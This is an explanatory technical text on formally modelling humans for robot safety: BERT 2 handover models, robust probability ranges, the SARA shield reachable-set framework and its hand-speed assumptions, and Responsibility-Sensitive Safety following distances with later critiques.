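### Ways of modelling a person

The person in the BERT 2 model has only a few states. *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (Askarpour, 2020) reviews several richer ways to model people.

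Task models break a job into smaller and smaller actions. Receiving a table leg, for example, consists of confirming, looking, grasping and pulling. These models normally describe the correct way of doing the job, so an engineer has to add human mistakes separately. Each model also covers only one job, and it can still grow very large when several people work together.

Cognitive models represent the thinking behind a person's actions. ACT-R, which comes from psychology, has separate modules for the facts a person knows and the skills they can carry out. Programmable user models describe a person's goals and actions, and separate what the machine is doing from what the user believes it is doing. Such a model could represent someone who lets their hand drop because they wrongly think the robot is still holding the leg. Askarpour's main objection is that ACT-R was not designed for automated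 proof, and translating it takes a lot of time and training. *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture* (2019) turns an ACT-R model of a driver into a Markov chain that PRISM can check, but the number of states grows exponentially as the model becomes more precise. To keep that number manageable, the method replaces the car's exact sideways position with a choice between the left and right lanes.

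Other researchers start from a catalogue of typical errors. People leave out a step, repeat it, do it too early or too late, swap it with another, or do something else instead. An engineer can add these errors to a task model as extra choices, but the combinations multiply, as they did for the worker in the corridor. With six possible errors or the correct action at each of four steps, there are 2,401 ways to receive a table leg. Assigning probabilities to the errors helps separate likely ones from far-fetched ones. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a pharmacy study that converted experts' estimates of working conditions into human error rates, then used probabilistic model checking to compare alternative procedures. Askarpour warns that such figures depend heavily on the workplace and on the quality of the data.

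Probabilities can also come directly from observation. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite models learned from clinical records of diabetes patients with insulin pumps and from activity logs of an app with thousands of users. *Anticipate, Adapt, Act* (2026) gives a household robot a model of someone making toast, in which a person in the kitchen picks up a slice of bread with probability 0.625 and then puts it in the toaster with probability 0.6. Data this detailed is scarce, and Askarpour points out that phone and camera data may show a worker crossing a room but not handing a part to a robot's gripper.

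Many learned models are Markov chains, in which the next step depends only on the present state. *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a simple one to describe how people in a user study changed their preferred level of automation, and leaves more complex models to future work. But people also act on what they remember. For example, a volunteer whose gentle pull has just failed will probably pull harder next time. A Markov chain can represent this only if the state includes what happened last time, which makes the model larger.

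*Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior* (Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2014) models each driver separately. The subjects drove four courses in a car simulator while a camera tracked their posture and a phone app prompted them to answer calls and texts. The researchers sorted the data into 150 types of situation, according to the road ahead and the driver's posture. For each type, they collected the driver's steering over the next 1.2 seconds and calculated where the car would end up. If a tenth of these paths left the road, the model gave that outcome a probability of 0.1. They then linked the situations into a chain covering a stretch of road with two bends, and used PRISM and their own software to calculate the chance of leaving the road. It was higher for distracted drivers than for attentive ones, and the gap varied from driver to driver.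 However, each modelled driver stayed either attentive or distracted for the whole stretch, whereas a real driver may look up from the phone partway round a bend.

### Ranges instead of single figures

A probability estimated from a hundred trials could easily be off by several percentage points. An engineer can instead give the model checker a range for each probability and have it assume the worst case within those ranges. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) explains how the checker finds that case. It first gives every outcome the lowest probability in its range. It then assigns the remaining probability, starting with the worst outcome and raising each one to the top of its range before moving to the next.

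In the BERT 2 trials, for example, the robot dropped the leg in 2% of trials, kept hold of it in 10% and handed it over in 88%. If the trials were independent, the 95% ranges would be roughly 1–7% for a drop, 6–17% for keeping the leg and 80–93% for success. The lowest values add up to 87%, which leaves 13 percentage points to assign. A drop is the worst outcome, so it gets six points, which bring it to its limit of 7%. The other seven raise keeping the leg to 13%, and success stays at 80%.

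Small differences in the success rate of a single handover grow over several handovers. A table with four legs needs four. If each has an 88% chance of succeeding at the first attempt, the chance that all four do is 60%. That chance falls to 41% if the rate for each handover is 80%, and rises to 75% if it is 93%.

These ranges describe an average over the volunteers, so they don't cover every individual. One volunteer, a roboticist with a doctorate, succeeded in only six trials out of ten. Someone whose true success rate was 60% would have a 13% chance of four successful handovers in a row, far below the 41% given as the worst case. An engineer can cover everybody's speed of movement by assuming a high enough maximum, but a range for a probability covers everybody only if it allows for differences between people as well as for the small number of trials.

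Ranges can also be too pessimistic. Sadigh and colleagues compared three ways of handling uncertainty in their driver models. They thought single probabilities could be too optimistic and separate ranges for each outcome could be too cautious. They preferred a third method, which considers all the outcomes together and keeps only combinations of probabilities that fit the observed data reasonably well. This excludes cases where the probabilities of several outcomes are at the extremes of their ranges at once. Their preference is plausible, but they didn't compare the methods' results with how often the drivers actually left the road.

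Unlike ordinary confidence intervals, their ranges also don't depend on the number of observations. At their 95% level, a measured probability of 10% always becomes a range of 9.5% to 10.5%. By comparison, an ordinary 95% interval for BERT 2's pressure failures, seven out of 98, runs from about 3.5% to 14%.

The checker is also pessimistic because it usually treats the ranges in different situations as unrelated. The worst value on a straight road may belong to a timid driver who brakes for no reason, and the worst value in a bend to a reckless one. The checker can combine the two into a driver who doesn't exist, which produces a false alarm. Suilen and colleagues explain that linking the ranges would avoid this, but would make the calculation NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Puggelli, Li and colleagues (2013) proved in *Polynomial-Time Verification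 of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties* that when the ranges are unrelated, the time needed to check many properties grows only polynomially with the size of the model. Their examples were computer protocols, and in one, allowing for uncertainty raised the computed probability of failure by a factor of up to about 15. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) extends such methods to games between independent decision-makers.

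### Predicting whether a stranger will help

In an emergency, a robot may have to estimate how someone it has never seen before will behave. The main example in *FormIDEAble* is a rescue robot that finds someone who has fallen during an evacuation. It can ask a nearby survivor to help or call a professional first responder, who may be needed elsewhere. The approach draws on social identity theory, according to which people tend to act on the values of a group they feel part of. Survivors who see themselves as a group are more likely to help one another. The framework's predictor estimates from visible cues whether a particular survivor feels part of such a group.

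The researchers tested the robot in 4,000 simulated evacuations. With 800 evacuees and only nine first responders, the robot made fewer calls than when it always called a first responder, and evacuation took about as long. With smaller crowds and varying numbers of responders, the reduction in calls was negligible. The formal model predicted whether help would arrive within the time limit with precision and recall above 93%.

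In a separate test, one survivor could help only one of two victims, one of whom was a child. When the researchers asked only for the fastest possible rescue, the robot's strategy did not consistently improve the child's chances. When they made the child's priority an explicit requirement, the strategy improved those chances substantially, and the rescue took only slightly longer.

The evacuations were all simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that people in real emergencies may behave differently. They also trained the predictor on 100 runs of the same simulator. The good results therefore show that the robot can learn how simulated survivors behave, much as the tuned BERT 2 models reproduced the trials they were tuned to. The researchers plan to calibrate the model with real crowd data.

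They also leave open how errors in the predictor affect the safety guarantee. Suppose the robot must ensure at least a 90% chance of timely help. If it estimates a 92% chance from asking the survivor, it would ask the survivor. But if the evidence supported only a range of 80% to 96%, a checker that assumes the lowest value would rule this out, and the robot would call one of the nine first responders instead.

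## A robot arm that must allow for any movement of the worker

Probabilities for human behaviour are only as reliable as the data behind them. An engineer can avoid needing such data by not predicting what a person intends and assuming only that no part of the body moves faster than a fixed speed. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) take this approach in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, which describes SARA shield, a safety program for robot arms that work within reach of people. Other software, possibly an unverified neural network, plans the arm's movements. SARA shield lets the arm follow a plan only while it can prove that the arm will either stop in time or touch the person too gently to injure them.

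### Everywhere a hand could be

The proof relies on reachable sets, which contain every position or state a person or machine could be in at a given time, under the stated limits. If a hand starts at a known point and never exceeds a speed v, after t seconds it must be inside a ball of radius vt around that point. At 1.6 metres per second, the radius after half a second is 0.8 metres and the ball has a volume of about 2.1 cubic metres. At 2.0 metres per second, the radius is 1.0 metre and the volume about 4.2 cubic metres. Raising the assumed speed by a quarter therefore nearly doubles the space where the hand might be.

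The ball is an over-approximation, since no real hand could reach every point in it. A hand at the end of an outstretched arm can't travel another 0.8 metres outwards unless the body follows, and a hand moving left needs time to turn back. The ball covers even a sudden lunge for a dropped screw, as long as the hand stays below the speed limit.

SARA shield makes this calculation for the hands, arms, torso and head. It represents each body part as a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, because a computer can check very quickly whether two capsules overlap. It also enlarges the capsules to allow for errors and delays in the system that tracks the worker. The robot arm's reachable set is much smaller, since the robot follows a known path with a small, bounded error.

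The shield has to account for the worker's possible movements only until the arm could stop, so good brakes greatly reduce the movement it must allow for. An arm that stops in a tenth of a second has to allow for just 16 centimetres of hand movement.

### One control cycle

The shield repeats its check about 167 times a second on the group's real robot. Each time, it builds a short trial movement from the next step of the plan, followed by braking along the same path until the arm stops. It divides this movement into short intervals and computes where each of the worker's body parts and each link of the arm could be during each interval. If the regions for a link and a body part don't overlap, the two cannot touch. If they do overlap, the shield checks whether the arm's kinetic energy at that link would be below the injury limit for that body part.

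If every combination passes in every interval, the arm carries out the one planned step. Otherwise, it carries out the braking movement from the last trial that passed.

This keeps the worker safe indefinitely, by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. Suppose that at some moment it has a verified way to stop. If the next trial passes, the arm takes one step, and the rest of that trial is a newly verified way to stop. If the trial fails, the arm follows the old braking movement, which the shield has already checked against everywhere the worker could reach before the arm stops. In both cases the arm still has a verified way to stop at the next moment, so the same reasoning applies again. The earlier check covers anything the worker does in the meantime, as long as they stay below the speed limit.

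Stopping is a better fallback for a robot arm than for a car in the fast lane, because a stationary arm rarely endangers anyone. But it could hold someone's hand against a table. SARA shield limits only the initial impact, and Thumm and colleagues leave it to a separate mechanism to relieve any lasting pressure.

### Touching without hurting

An earlier version of the shield required the arm never to touch anyone while moving. SARA shield keeps the same model of the worker but relaxes this requirement. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, allows both approaches. Under "speed and separation monitoring", the robot must stop before a person can reach it. Under "power and force limiting", it may touch people if the force, pressure or energy stays below a limit that depends on the body part. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety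 Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* that the standard recently absorbed an older specification for robots that share space with people.

ISO 10218 also distinguishes between contacts that trap a body part and contacts that leave it free to move away. For an edged tool striking a hand, SARA shield uses a limit of 0.02 joules if the hand could be trapped and 0.375 joules if it is free. An arm with an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms, as in one of the group's tests, could then move at about 0.10 metres per second in the first case and 0.42 in the second. If every contact had to be treated as one that might trap someone, the arm would have to move very slowly whenever a person was near.

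The shield can rule out trapping a body part against a table or wall if the body part can't reach the surface in time, if the gap between the arm and the surface is wider than the body part is thick, or if every point of the link is moving away from the surface. It applies similar checks to gaps between two links of the arm. It treats two hands that might be on top of each other as one thicker body part. It uses a thickness that 95% of people don't exceed, and assumes that someone will inform the system if a particularly large person works there.

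The standard also includes a simpler rule that counts any contact with a blunt robot as safe below 0.25 metres per second. Thumm and colleagues argue that this is not enough for heavy robots. Even the 4.26-kilogram arm would have 0.13 joules of kinetic energy at that speed, which exceeds the standard's own limit of 0.11 joules for the face.

The energy limits are uncertain. Studies of when people begin to feel pain have produced widely varying results, and the limits for sharp tools assume that human skin behaves like the skin of an animal's dew claws. The limits also come from different kinds of experiment. The limit for striking a free hand is 2.0 joules for a wedge but only 0.49 for a blunt surface, apparently because the first figure comes from tests of skin damage and the second is closer to the onset of pain. The shield may protect a worker from injury but not from a painful knock.

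### How much the arm gets done

Thumm and colleagues recorded six people who each did five three-minute tasks in the arm's workspace, such as stacking blocks, solving a puzzle and driving in screws. The arm stood still during these 30 recordings. The researchers then simulated how far it would have got through a pick-and-place movement under different safety rules, compared with an arm that ignored the person. The averages for a blunt tool were as follows.

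| Rule for the arm | Progress compared with an unrestricted arm |
|---|---|
| Stop whenever anyone is within 1.17 metres of the base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 metres per second | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment that still avoids contact | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

The fixed zone performs so badly partly because all five tasks took place close to the arm. It would perform much better in a factory where people only occasionally walk past. The last three rules use the same model of the worker, so the improvement from 59.2% to 92.6% came from relaxing the requirement. Allowing gentle contact added 23 percentage points, and distinguishing contacts that trap the worker from those that don't added another ten.

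People might have moved differently around a working arm. When a user did the same tasks beside the real arm as it moved, SARA shield achieved 93.7% and last-moment stopping 55.9%, both close to the simulated figures.

The group also checked that the impacts were as gentle as calculated. For contacts that trap a body part, the arm struck a force sensor that imitated the stiffness of five body parts, using four tool shapes and five repetitions of each combination. None of the 100 impacts exceeded its limit. The researchers entered the position of the imitation body part by hand, so these tests did not measure how well the system tracks a real one.

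For free contacts, the arm struck a pendulum of varying weight 145 times, and the researchers calculated from the height of each swing how much energy the pendulum had received. It was always below the limit. The researchers infer that the arm's energy was below the limit too, but this does not follow. A pendulum cannot gain more energy than the arm had, so its swing gives a minimum for the arm's energy, not a maximum. The two would be almost equal in a perfectly elastic collision with a pendulum about as heavy as the arm's effective mass. One of the pendulums was that heavy, but the researchers suspect that the faster collisions were not elastic. The result still shows that the struck object received less energy than the limit, which is arguably what matters to the person.

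### What the worker must still not do

The guarantee depends on a few assumptions. The tracking system's error and delay, and the arm's deviation from its path, must stay within known bounds. The shield must have a map of every surface against which the arm could trap someone. No part of the worker's body may approach the arm at more than 1.6 metres per second, and the worker must not actively move into harmful contact.

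The last assumption excludes some ordinary movements as well as deliberate recklessness. The shield limits the arm's energy but doesn't account for the person's, so the impact could be harder than calculated whenever the person is moving towards the arm. A hand with an effective mass of about 0.6 kilograms, moving at the 1.6 metres per second that the model permits, carries 0.77 joules, well above the 0.49 allowed for a blunt impact. A worker who reaches quickly for a part and hits the arm could therefore exceed the limit even if the arm has already stopped. The same is true of hitting a wall or shelf, so the assumption is a sensible way to divide responsibility, and Thumm and colleagues note that most methods of this kind make it. However, the shield allows for any movement below the speed limit only when it calculates where the worker could be, not how hard a collision would be.

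### Where the speed limit comes from

Thumm and colleagues take 1.6 metres per second from the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, a standard for placing safeguards such as light curtains far enough from dangerous machinery. That edition seems to have had two speeds, because a 2008 draft, summarised in GlobalSpec's *DSF/prEN ISO 13855*, assumed 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2.0 for the arms.

The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), keeps both. The safeguard must be at least as far from the hazard as a person could move before the machine is safe, plus some extra distance. According to *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the safety equipment maker Pilz, engineers use 2.0 metres per second for the upper limbs. If this gives a distance of more than half a metre, they may recalculate with 1.6 metres per second, but the result must not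 be less than half a metre, presumably because nobody can reach much farther than that without walking.

For a machine that takes half a second to stop, the first calculation gives 1.0 metre and the second 0.8, so the standard accepts 0.8 metres before supplements. For a machine that stops in 0.2 seconds, the first calculation gives 0.40 metres and the higher speed applies, but SARA shield would allow for only 0.32 metres. Its limit on the worker's speed is therefore too low under the standard at close range, where the shield is most useful. This is easy to correct, and the group's later work uses 2.0 metres per second, which makes the reachable sets larger.

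Neither figure is a physical maximum. ISO calls them "time tested and proven in practical experience", and warns that other kinds of approach can be faster. The standard does not cover running, jumping or falling, or people under 14. The shield's proof may not cover a worker who trips and falls towards the arm either.

### Hands that break the limit

For decades, researchers have measured hands moving faster than 1.6 metres per second. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, also uses this speed to set how far a metal press's start buttons must be from the point where it closes. In *Evaluating the OSHA hand speed constant for stamping press applications*, Garnett, Davis and colleagues trace the figure to a 1935 experiment by Löbl, who timed five men in 79 trials and took the fastest result, 1.58 metres per second, as the maximum speed of a human hand. By 1987, later studies had found so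 many exceptions that NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety, warned employers that the figure did not protect every worker.

Garnett and colleagues asked 60 students aged 19 to 30 to move a hand as fast as they could from a button to a target on a mock press, while cameras tracked their fingertips. From buttons at waist height, 95% of people would move at an estimated 1.51 metres per second or less. From buttons at shoulder height, that figure rose to 2.83, and the 1.6 limit would have protected fewer than one person in ten. The average from shoulder height was about 2.2 metres per second, so ISO's higher figure would not have covered most people either. These speeds are averages over the whole reach, so the hands must have moved faster at their peak.

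The students were reaching into a padded wooden frame with no moving parts, so a press operator who could lose a finger might well be slower. But the researchers excluded the fastest man, who reached 3.56 metres per second, from the shoulder-height results as an outlier. Removing outliers is common when estimating a percentile, but a proof meant to hold for every worker has to hold for him too.

Suppose, for example, that the arm needs 0.2 seconds to stop, that it may not touch anyone while moving, and that a hand is heading for its path at 2.8 metres per second. The shield assumes that hands move at no more than 1.6 metres per second, so it starts to brake when the hand is 0.32 metres away, the farthest a hand could travel in 0.2 seconds at that speed. The hand arrives after 0.11 seconds, when a steadily braking arm still has 43% of its speed. The shield measures the hand's position many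 times on the way, but this doesn't help because the arm is already braking as hard as it can. A limit of 3.6 metres per second would cover the average speed of everyone in the results of Garnett and colleagues, but the ball around each hand would have 11 times the volume.

### Adding predictions

Most human movement is far slower and more predictable than the worst case, so a robot arm can use predictions to plan its work, provided the safety argument doesn't depend on them. *Spatio-Temporal Avoidance of Predicted Occupancy in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Flowers, Faroni and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that routes an arm around where a worker is likely to be at each moment of a repetitive task. A separate controller slows or stops the arm according to the worker's actual distance. If the prediction is wrong, the arm loses time, but the controller still applies the safety rule.

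Parma and colleagues include a prediction of the person's movement in the safety calculation. Their controller measures the person's acceleration and treats it as constant while the robot brakes. In a simulation of just over four hours, a conventional controller based on a constant approach speed of 1.6 metres per second completed 41 laps of a task. The simpler of two new controllers completed 994, although it strayed much farther from the planned path. A buffer of 25 centimetres is meant to absorb sudden changes in the person's movement. A hand that accelerates from rest to 2.2 metres per second in 0.22 seconds would use up the whole buffer in that time, but the robot would need more than half a second to stop from one metre per second, given the reaction time and braking rate that the researchers report.

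In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) attach a statistical guarantee to the prediction. Their system watches the worker through cameras, without the reflective markers that motion tracking often needs. A neural network uses two seconds of movement to predict the positions of 13 joints over the next 0.4 seconds, and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The system then draws a sphere around each predicted position, and SARA shield uses these spheres instead of the balls based on top speed.

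Conformal prediction determines how large the spheres must be. The researchers run the network on recorded movements that were not used to train it. The score for each movement is the actual error divided by the uncertainty that the network estimated. If there are 99 scores and the spheres should contain the joint 90% of the time, the 90th smallest score sets the radius. A new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than that 90th score. The radius is the 90th score multiplied by the network's estimated uncertainty. The method works however poor the network is, although a poor network needs larger spheres. It requires the new movements to be "exchangeable" with the recorded ones, which roughly means that they come from the same population.

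The researchers aimed for the spheres to contain the joints 99.99% of the time. The typical sphere had a volume of 0.09 cubic metres, 7.6 times smaller than the 0.69 cubic metres of a ball based on a speed of 2.0 metres per second. Joints fell outside their spheres 1.6 times in 10,000 rather than the intended 1. The researchers sized the spheres using one person's movements and tested them on another's, so the two sets of movements may not have been exchangeable.

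A missed joint is dangerous only if the arm happens to be there. To estimate how often that would occur, Thumm and colleagues replayed the failed predictions from the test at 265 billion random positions around a simulated arm. Four of these replays led to a dangerous collision. From this they calculated, with 99.999% confidence, that the system would have at most 0.95 dangerous failures per million hours, just below the limit of one per million hours that collaborative robots commonly have to meet. They point out that their system lacks the safeguards against hardware and software faults that certification also requires.

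The calculation assumes that a person is in the arm's path for 2.3 minutes of every hour. If the risk rises in proportion, someone there for 23 minutes would face up to ten times as many failures, and the system would miss the target. The high confidence also applies only to movements like those in the test, which all came from one person. Running many trials doesn't make up for testing so few people, which was also a problem with the volunteers who took table legs from the handover robot.

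In trials with a real arm, the robot always stopped before the operator could reach it. The system assumes that exactly one person is present. When an image looks unlike anything in the training data, the system relies on its earlier predictions, which the statistical guarantee does not strictly cover. The researchers removed all test data in which a body part moved faster than 2.0 metres per second, so the failure rate does not account for the fast reaches that Garnett and colleagues measured.

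## Following another car: a rule that assumes reasonable drivers

A robot arm can usually protect people by stopping, but a car that stops on a motorway may still be hit by other traffic. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) start by admitting that no car in traffic can be guaranteed to avoid accidents. They give the example of a car with others in front, behind and on both sides, which cannot escape if one of them steers into it. Such situations arise on every busy road with more than two lanes, so a car could avoid them only by staying parked.

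Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) requires that a self-driving car never cause a crash and that it be careful enough to make up for reasonable mistakes by others. The idea comes from tort law, under which people owe a "duty of care" to anyone their actions could harm. Human drivers meet this duty by making reasonable assumptions about each other, since nobody could drive while allowing for the worst that everyone else might do. RSS expresses such assumptions mathematically. It has five rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see far, and avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

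The three researchers worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. They wanted a proof partly because they thought no practical amount of test driving could show that a car is safe enough. In *Responsibility sensitive safety unwritten rules of the road*, Mobileye describes RSS as the basis of its automated cars' driving policy.

### The safe distance

The simplest rule covers one car following another in a single lane. In the worst case, the leader brakes hard without warning. The follower takes a moment to react, and may even be accelerating during that moment. It then brakes, and must stop before it reaches the leader. The smallest gap that allows this is

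d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

- v is the follower's speed and u is the leader's.
- ρ is the response time, the longest the follower may take to start braking.
- a is the follower's greatest possible acceleration during that time.
- b is the least braking the follower will then apply.
- B is the hardest braking the follower assumes the leader capable of.

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The first two terms give the distance the follower covers while reacting, and the third gives its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term is the leader's braking distance, which reduces the required gap because the leader keeps moving forward while it brakes.

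Suppose both cars travel at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour), the response time is one second, a is 2 m/s² and b is 4 m/s². The follower covers 26 metres while reacting and another 91 while braking, or 117 in all. The gap it needs then depends on B. The last column assumes that every car keeps exactly this gap and is five metres long.

| Leader's hardest braking (B) | Leader's braking distance | Safe gap | Cars per lane per hour |
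|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 52 m | 65 m | 1,280 |
| 8 m/s² | 39 m | 78 m | 1,080 |
| 10 m/s² | 31 m | 86 m | 990 |
| Stops at once | 0 m | 117 m | 740 |

The response time matters just as much. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, cites a response time of 0.3 seconds, a and b as above, and B at 8 m/s². These values reduce the gap from 78 metres to 50, about what drivers leave if they follow the two-second rule.

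### Why the follower never hits the leader

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is shorter than d. The follower must then make the "proper response". For the first ρ seconds it may do anything except accelerate faster than a. After that it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops and the gap is still too short, it must not set off.

The proof is by induction, like the one for SARA shield. The follower sets off with a safe gap, and the gap must become dangerous before it can reach zero. When it becomes dangerous, it has only just fallen below d, which is by definition enough distance for the follower to react and brake without hitting the leader. So no crash happens before the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped. A stopped follower waits until the gap is safe. In both cases the follower continues from a safe gap, so the same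 argument applies to every later dangerous moment. The proof requires that the leader never brakes harder than B and never rolls backwards.

In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) checked the argument with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. Their model allows both cars any acceleration within the limits, so the result covers every driving style that obeys the rule. The proof relies mainly on showing that, at every moment of the journey, the follower would stop behind the leader if the follower braked at b and the leader at B from then on.

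They also proved that the formula cannot be improved under its own assumptions, because with any gap shorter than d, some permitted sequence of actions ends in a crash. An engineer who wants cars to drive closer together must assume more about the leader or build a follower that reacts or brakes better.

Applying RSS takes little extra work when there are more cars, whereas extra people multiplied the work of checking the factory cart. The car calculates the highest acceleration that the rule allows for each other car, and obeys the lowest of these limits. This works because the rule never requires a car to speed up. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a duty to accelerate when another car approaches fast from behind would make this method fail. A car could then have to speed up for the car behind and brake for the one in front.

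Hasuo describes the rules as a contract in which each vehicle must behave responsibly and may rely on the others to do the same. If every vehicle keeps to the contract, there are no accidents, a state Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia".

### A leader that brakes too hard

Suppose an engineer sets B at 6 m/s², so the follower keeps a gap of 65 metres. A leader with good tyres then brakes at 10 m/s² and stops after 31 metres, which puts it 96 metres from where the follower was when the braking began. In the worst case the rule permits, the follower needs 117 metres to stop, so it hits the stationary leader at about 13 m/s (46 km/h).

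The proof doesn't cover this case, because the leader broke one of its assumptions. The follower would still stop in time if it braked at 5.2 m/s² or more instead of the required minimum of 4, and a car in good condition can brake that hard on a dry road.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the choice of B as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. A high value makes the model sounder, because real lead cars rarely exceed it, but it also makes the following car drive more cautiously. At the extreme, the follower treats every car ahead as stationary, which in the example would cut the number of cars a lane can carry by more than 40%. The researchers also worry that an overly defensive car would confuse human drivers.

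The follower cannot know how good the leader's brakes are, so the researchers want regulators to set the values. These would in effect be an official statement of what drivers may assume about each other. They could differ between human and robotic drivers and between dry and icy roads.

Mobileye gives the example of a residential street with parked cars on both sides. The safest car would crawl along in case a child on a fast electric bike shot out from between the parked cars. No human drives like that, and the company concludes that society accepts a "reasonable risk" so that traffic can move. This is a fair description of how people drive, but it means that B can't be set from physics alone, because choosing it is partly a decision about how many crashes to accept.

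The right level of caution also depends on the purpose. *ScenePilot* (2026), which presents a method for generating difficult test scenes, describes RSS's cautious distances as desirable for cars on the road but unhelpful for finding their weaknesses. The method uses a version of these distances closer to the physical limits, and looks for scenes that a car could survive but that the driving software being tested can't handle.

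Hasuo notes that the proof also leaves out physically possible events such as a comet hitting the leader and stopping it instantly. In his view, the follower would not be responsible for the resulting crash, just as it would not be if another car cut in recklessly. This is convincing for comets, which are extremely rare and nobody's fault, but hard braking is a more difficult case. If a leader brakes at 10 m/s² to avoid hitting a child, and a follower that kept the 65 metres required by the rule runs into it, neither car has done anything wrong. It is then not obvious under RSS who caused the crash, unless the regulator's choice of B also obliges drivers not to brake any harder.

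### Collisions the formula misses

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines the rule for following another car and finds that its formula can miss a collision because it compares only where the two cars come to rest. Intel, which owned Mobileye, supported the project.

Suppose the follower from the earlier example can brake at 8 m/s², and the leader is an old lorry that can brake at only 4. The follower needs 72 metres to stop, including its response time, and the lorry needs 78. Since the follower stops in a shorter distance, the formula gives a safe gap of zero. But the follower gains three metres on the lorry while reacting, and another 4.5 before its speed has dropped to the lorry's. With a gap of less than 7.5 metres, it would hit the lorry while both were still moving. The formula misses this collision because it compares only where the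 two vehicles would stop. Koopman and colleagues corrected this by also calculating how much the gap shrinks before the speeds are equal, and requiring the larger of that distance and the original safe gap.

The original proof assumes in passing that b is smaller than B, but the statement of the result omits this condition. Hasuo later called it crucial, and Strauss and Mitsch list it among their preconditions. An engineer who assumes that every leader has excellent brakes will never encounter the problem, which arises when someone tries to shorten the gap by accounting for a leader's poor brakes.

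### Roads, tyres and slime eels

Koopman and colleagues are more concerned that b and B are not constants. On a flat road, a car can brake at no more than μg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road. Downhill, the car presses less firmly on the road and gravity also pulls it forward. With μ at 0.7, the limit falls from 6.9 m/s² on the flat to 5.9 on a slope of one in ten. With μ at 0.1, as on ice, gravity cancels out the braking force on the same slope, so the car cannot stop.

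Cornering uses up some of the grip that braking needs. Brakes also weaken when they overheat or get wet from a puddle. The leader, meanwhile, may brake harder than expected because its owner has fitted better tyres or because the driver has strong legs. Some materials have a coefficient of friction above 1, so a rigorous proof can't assume B is at most g unless it also limits which tyres people may use.

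The two cars don't drive over exactly the same surface. In snow, the leader may brake on a cleared wheel track while the follower, slightly to one side, slides on ice. Koopman and colleagues also list sudden events that would violate the rule's assumptions. A falling boulder could stop the leader faster than any brakes could, a lorry could spill a load of slime eels across the road, or the leader could swerve and reveal a much slower car just ahead.

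They calculated safe gaps for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, with a response time of half a second. If the follower can brake at 0.6 g or more and the leader at no more than 1 g, the gap is about 40 metres. If the follower is on ice and may brake at only 0.05 g, the gap is 695 metres. A car that always allowed for the worst case would leave more than 700 metres even on a dry summer's day.

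The required gap is still 621 metres in their category for a follower on ice and a leader that can't brake harder than 0.3 g. If both cars could brake at exactly 0.1 g, about 51 metres would be enough. Most of the difference comes from allowing the leader six times as much grip as the follower. The handover models were pessimistic in the same way when the checker treated ranges of probabilities as unrelated. On a road, though, such a mismatch in grip can really occur, as the cleared wheel track shows.

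### Small regions instead of probabilities

An engineer could measure how braking varies in practice and put the resulting probability distribution through the formula to get a distribution of safe distances, then choose a distance that is long enough 99.9% of the time. Koopman and colleagues reject this approach because it could lose much of the benefit of having a proof. The original theorem rules out a crash for every behaviour within the limits. With a distribution, any practical distance has some chance of being too short, so the engineer has only an estimate of risk. That estimate depends most on the hardest-braking lead cars and the iciest patches of road, for which data are scarcest.

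They also object to choosing a "worst case" that is only probably the worst and treating it as certainly the worst, which they say "simply buries the problem".

Their alternative is to divide the car's operational design domain into small regions, which they call micro-ODDs, each with strict limits on conditions such as friction, slope and speed. One might cover a fairly flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 miles per hour, and another might cover icy hills. Engineers prove safety separately for each region, using the worst case within its limits. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car is in the region it has selected.

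The car would select a region using background knowledge as well as its sensors. On a near-freezing day, it would switch to an ice region before reaching a bridge, even if its sensors detected no ice. It would slow right down if a ball rolled into the street, because a child might be running after it. If conditions fell outside every planned region, the car would switch to a defensive region, where it would normally stop.

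Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that this may look like moving the uncertainty around, but it has practical advantages. Testers can physically reproduce the worst case calculated for each region. A manufacturer could also start with a car that drives at less than 20 kilometres per hour in most conditions, and add faster regions as engineers validate them. But the crash rate would still depend on how often the car selects the wrong region, and the researchers leave the mathematics of that choice to future work. Separate regions are also useful only if the car can tell them apart, which might require it to test its brakes from time to time.

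Moving between regions is a further difficulty. *Safety implications of runtime adaptation to changing operating conditions* (2022) studied one car following another through changing conditions and found that abruptly switching the RSS values can itself lead to critical situations. It proposes changing the values gradually.

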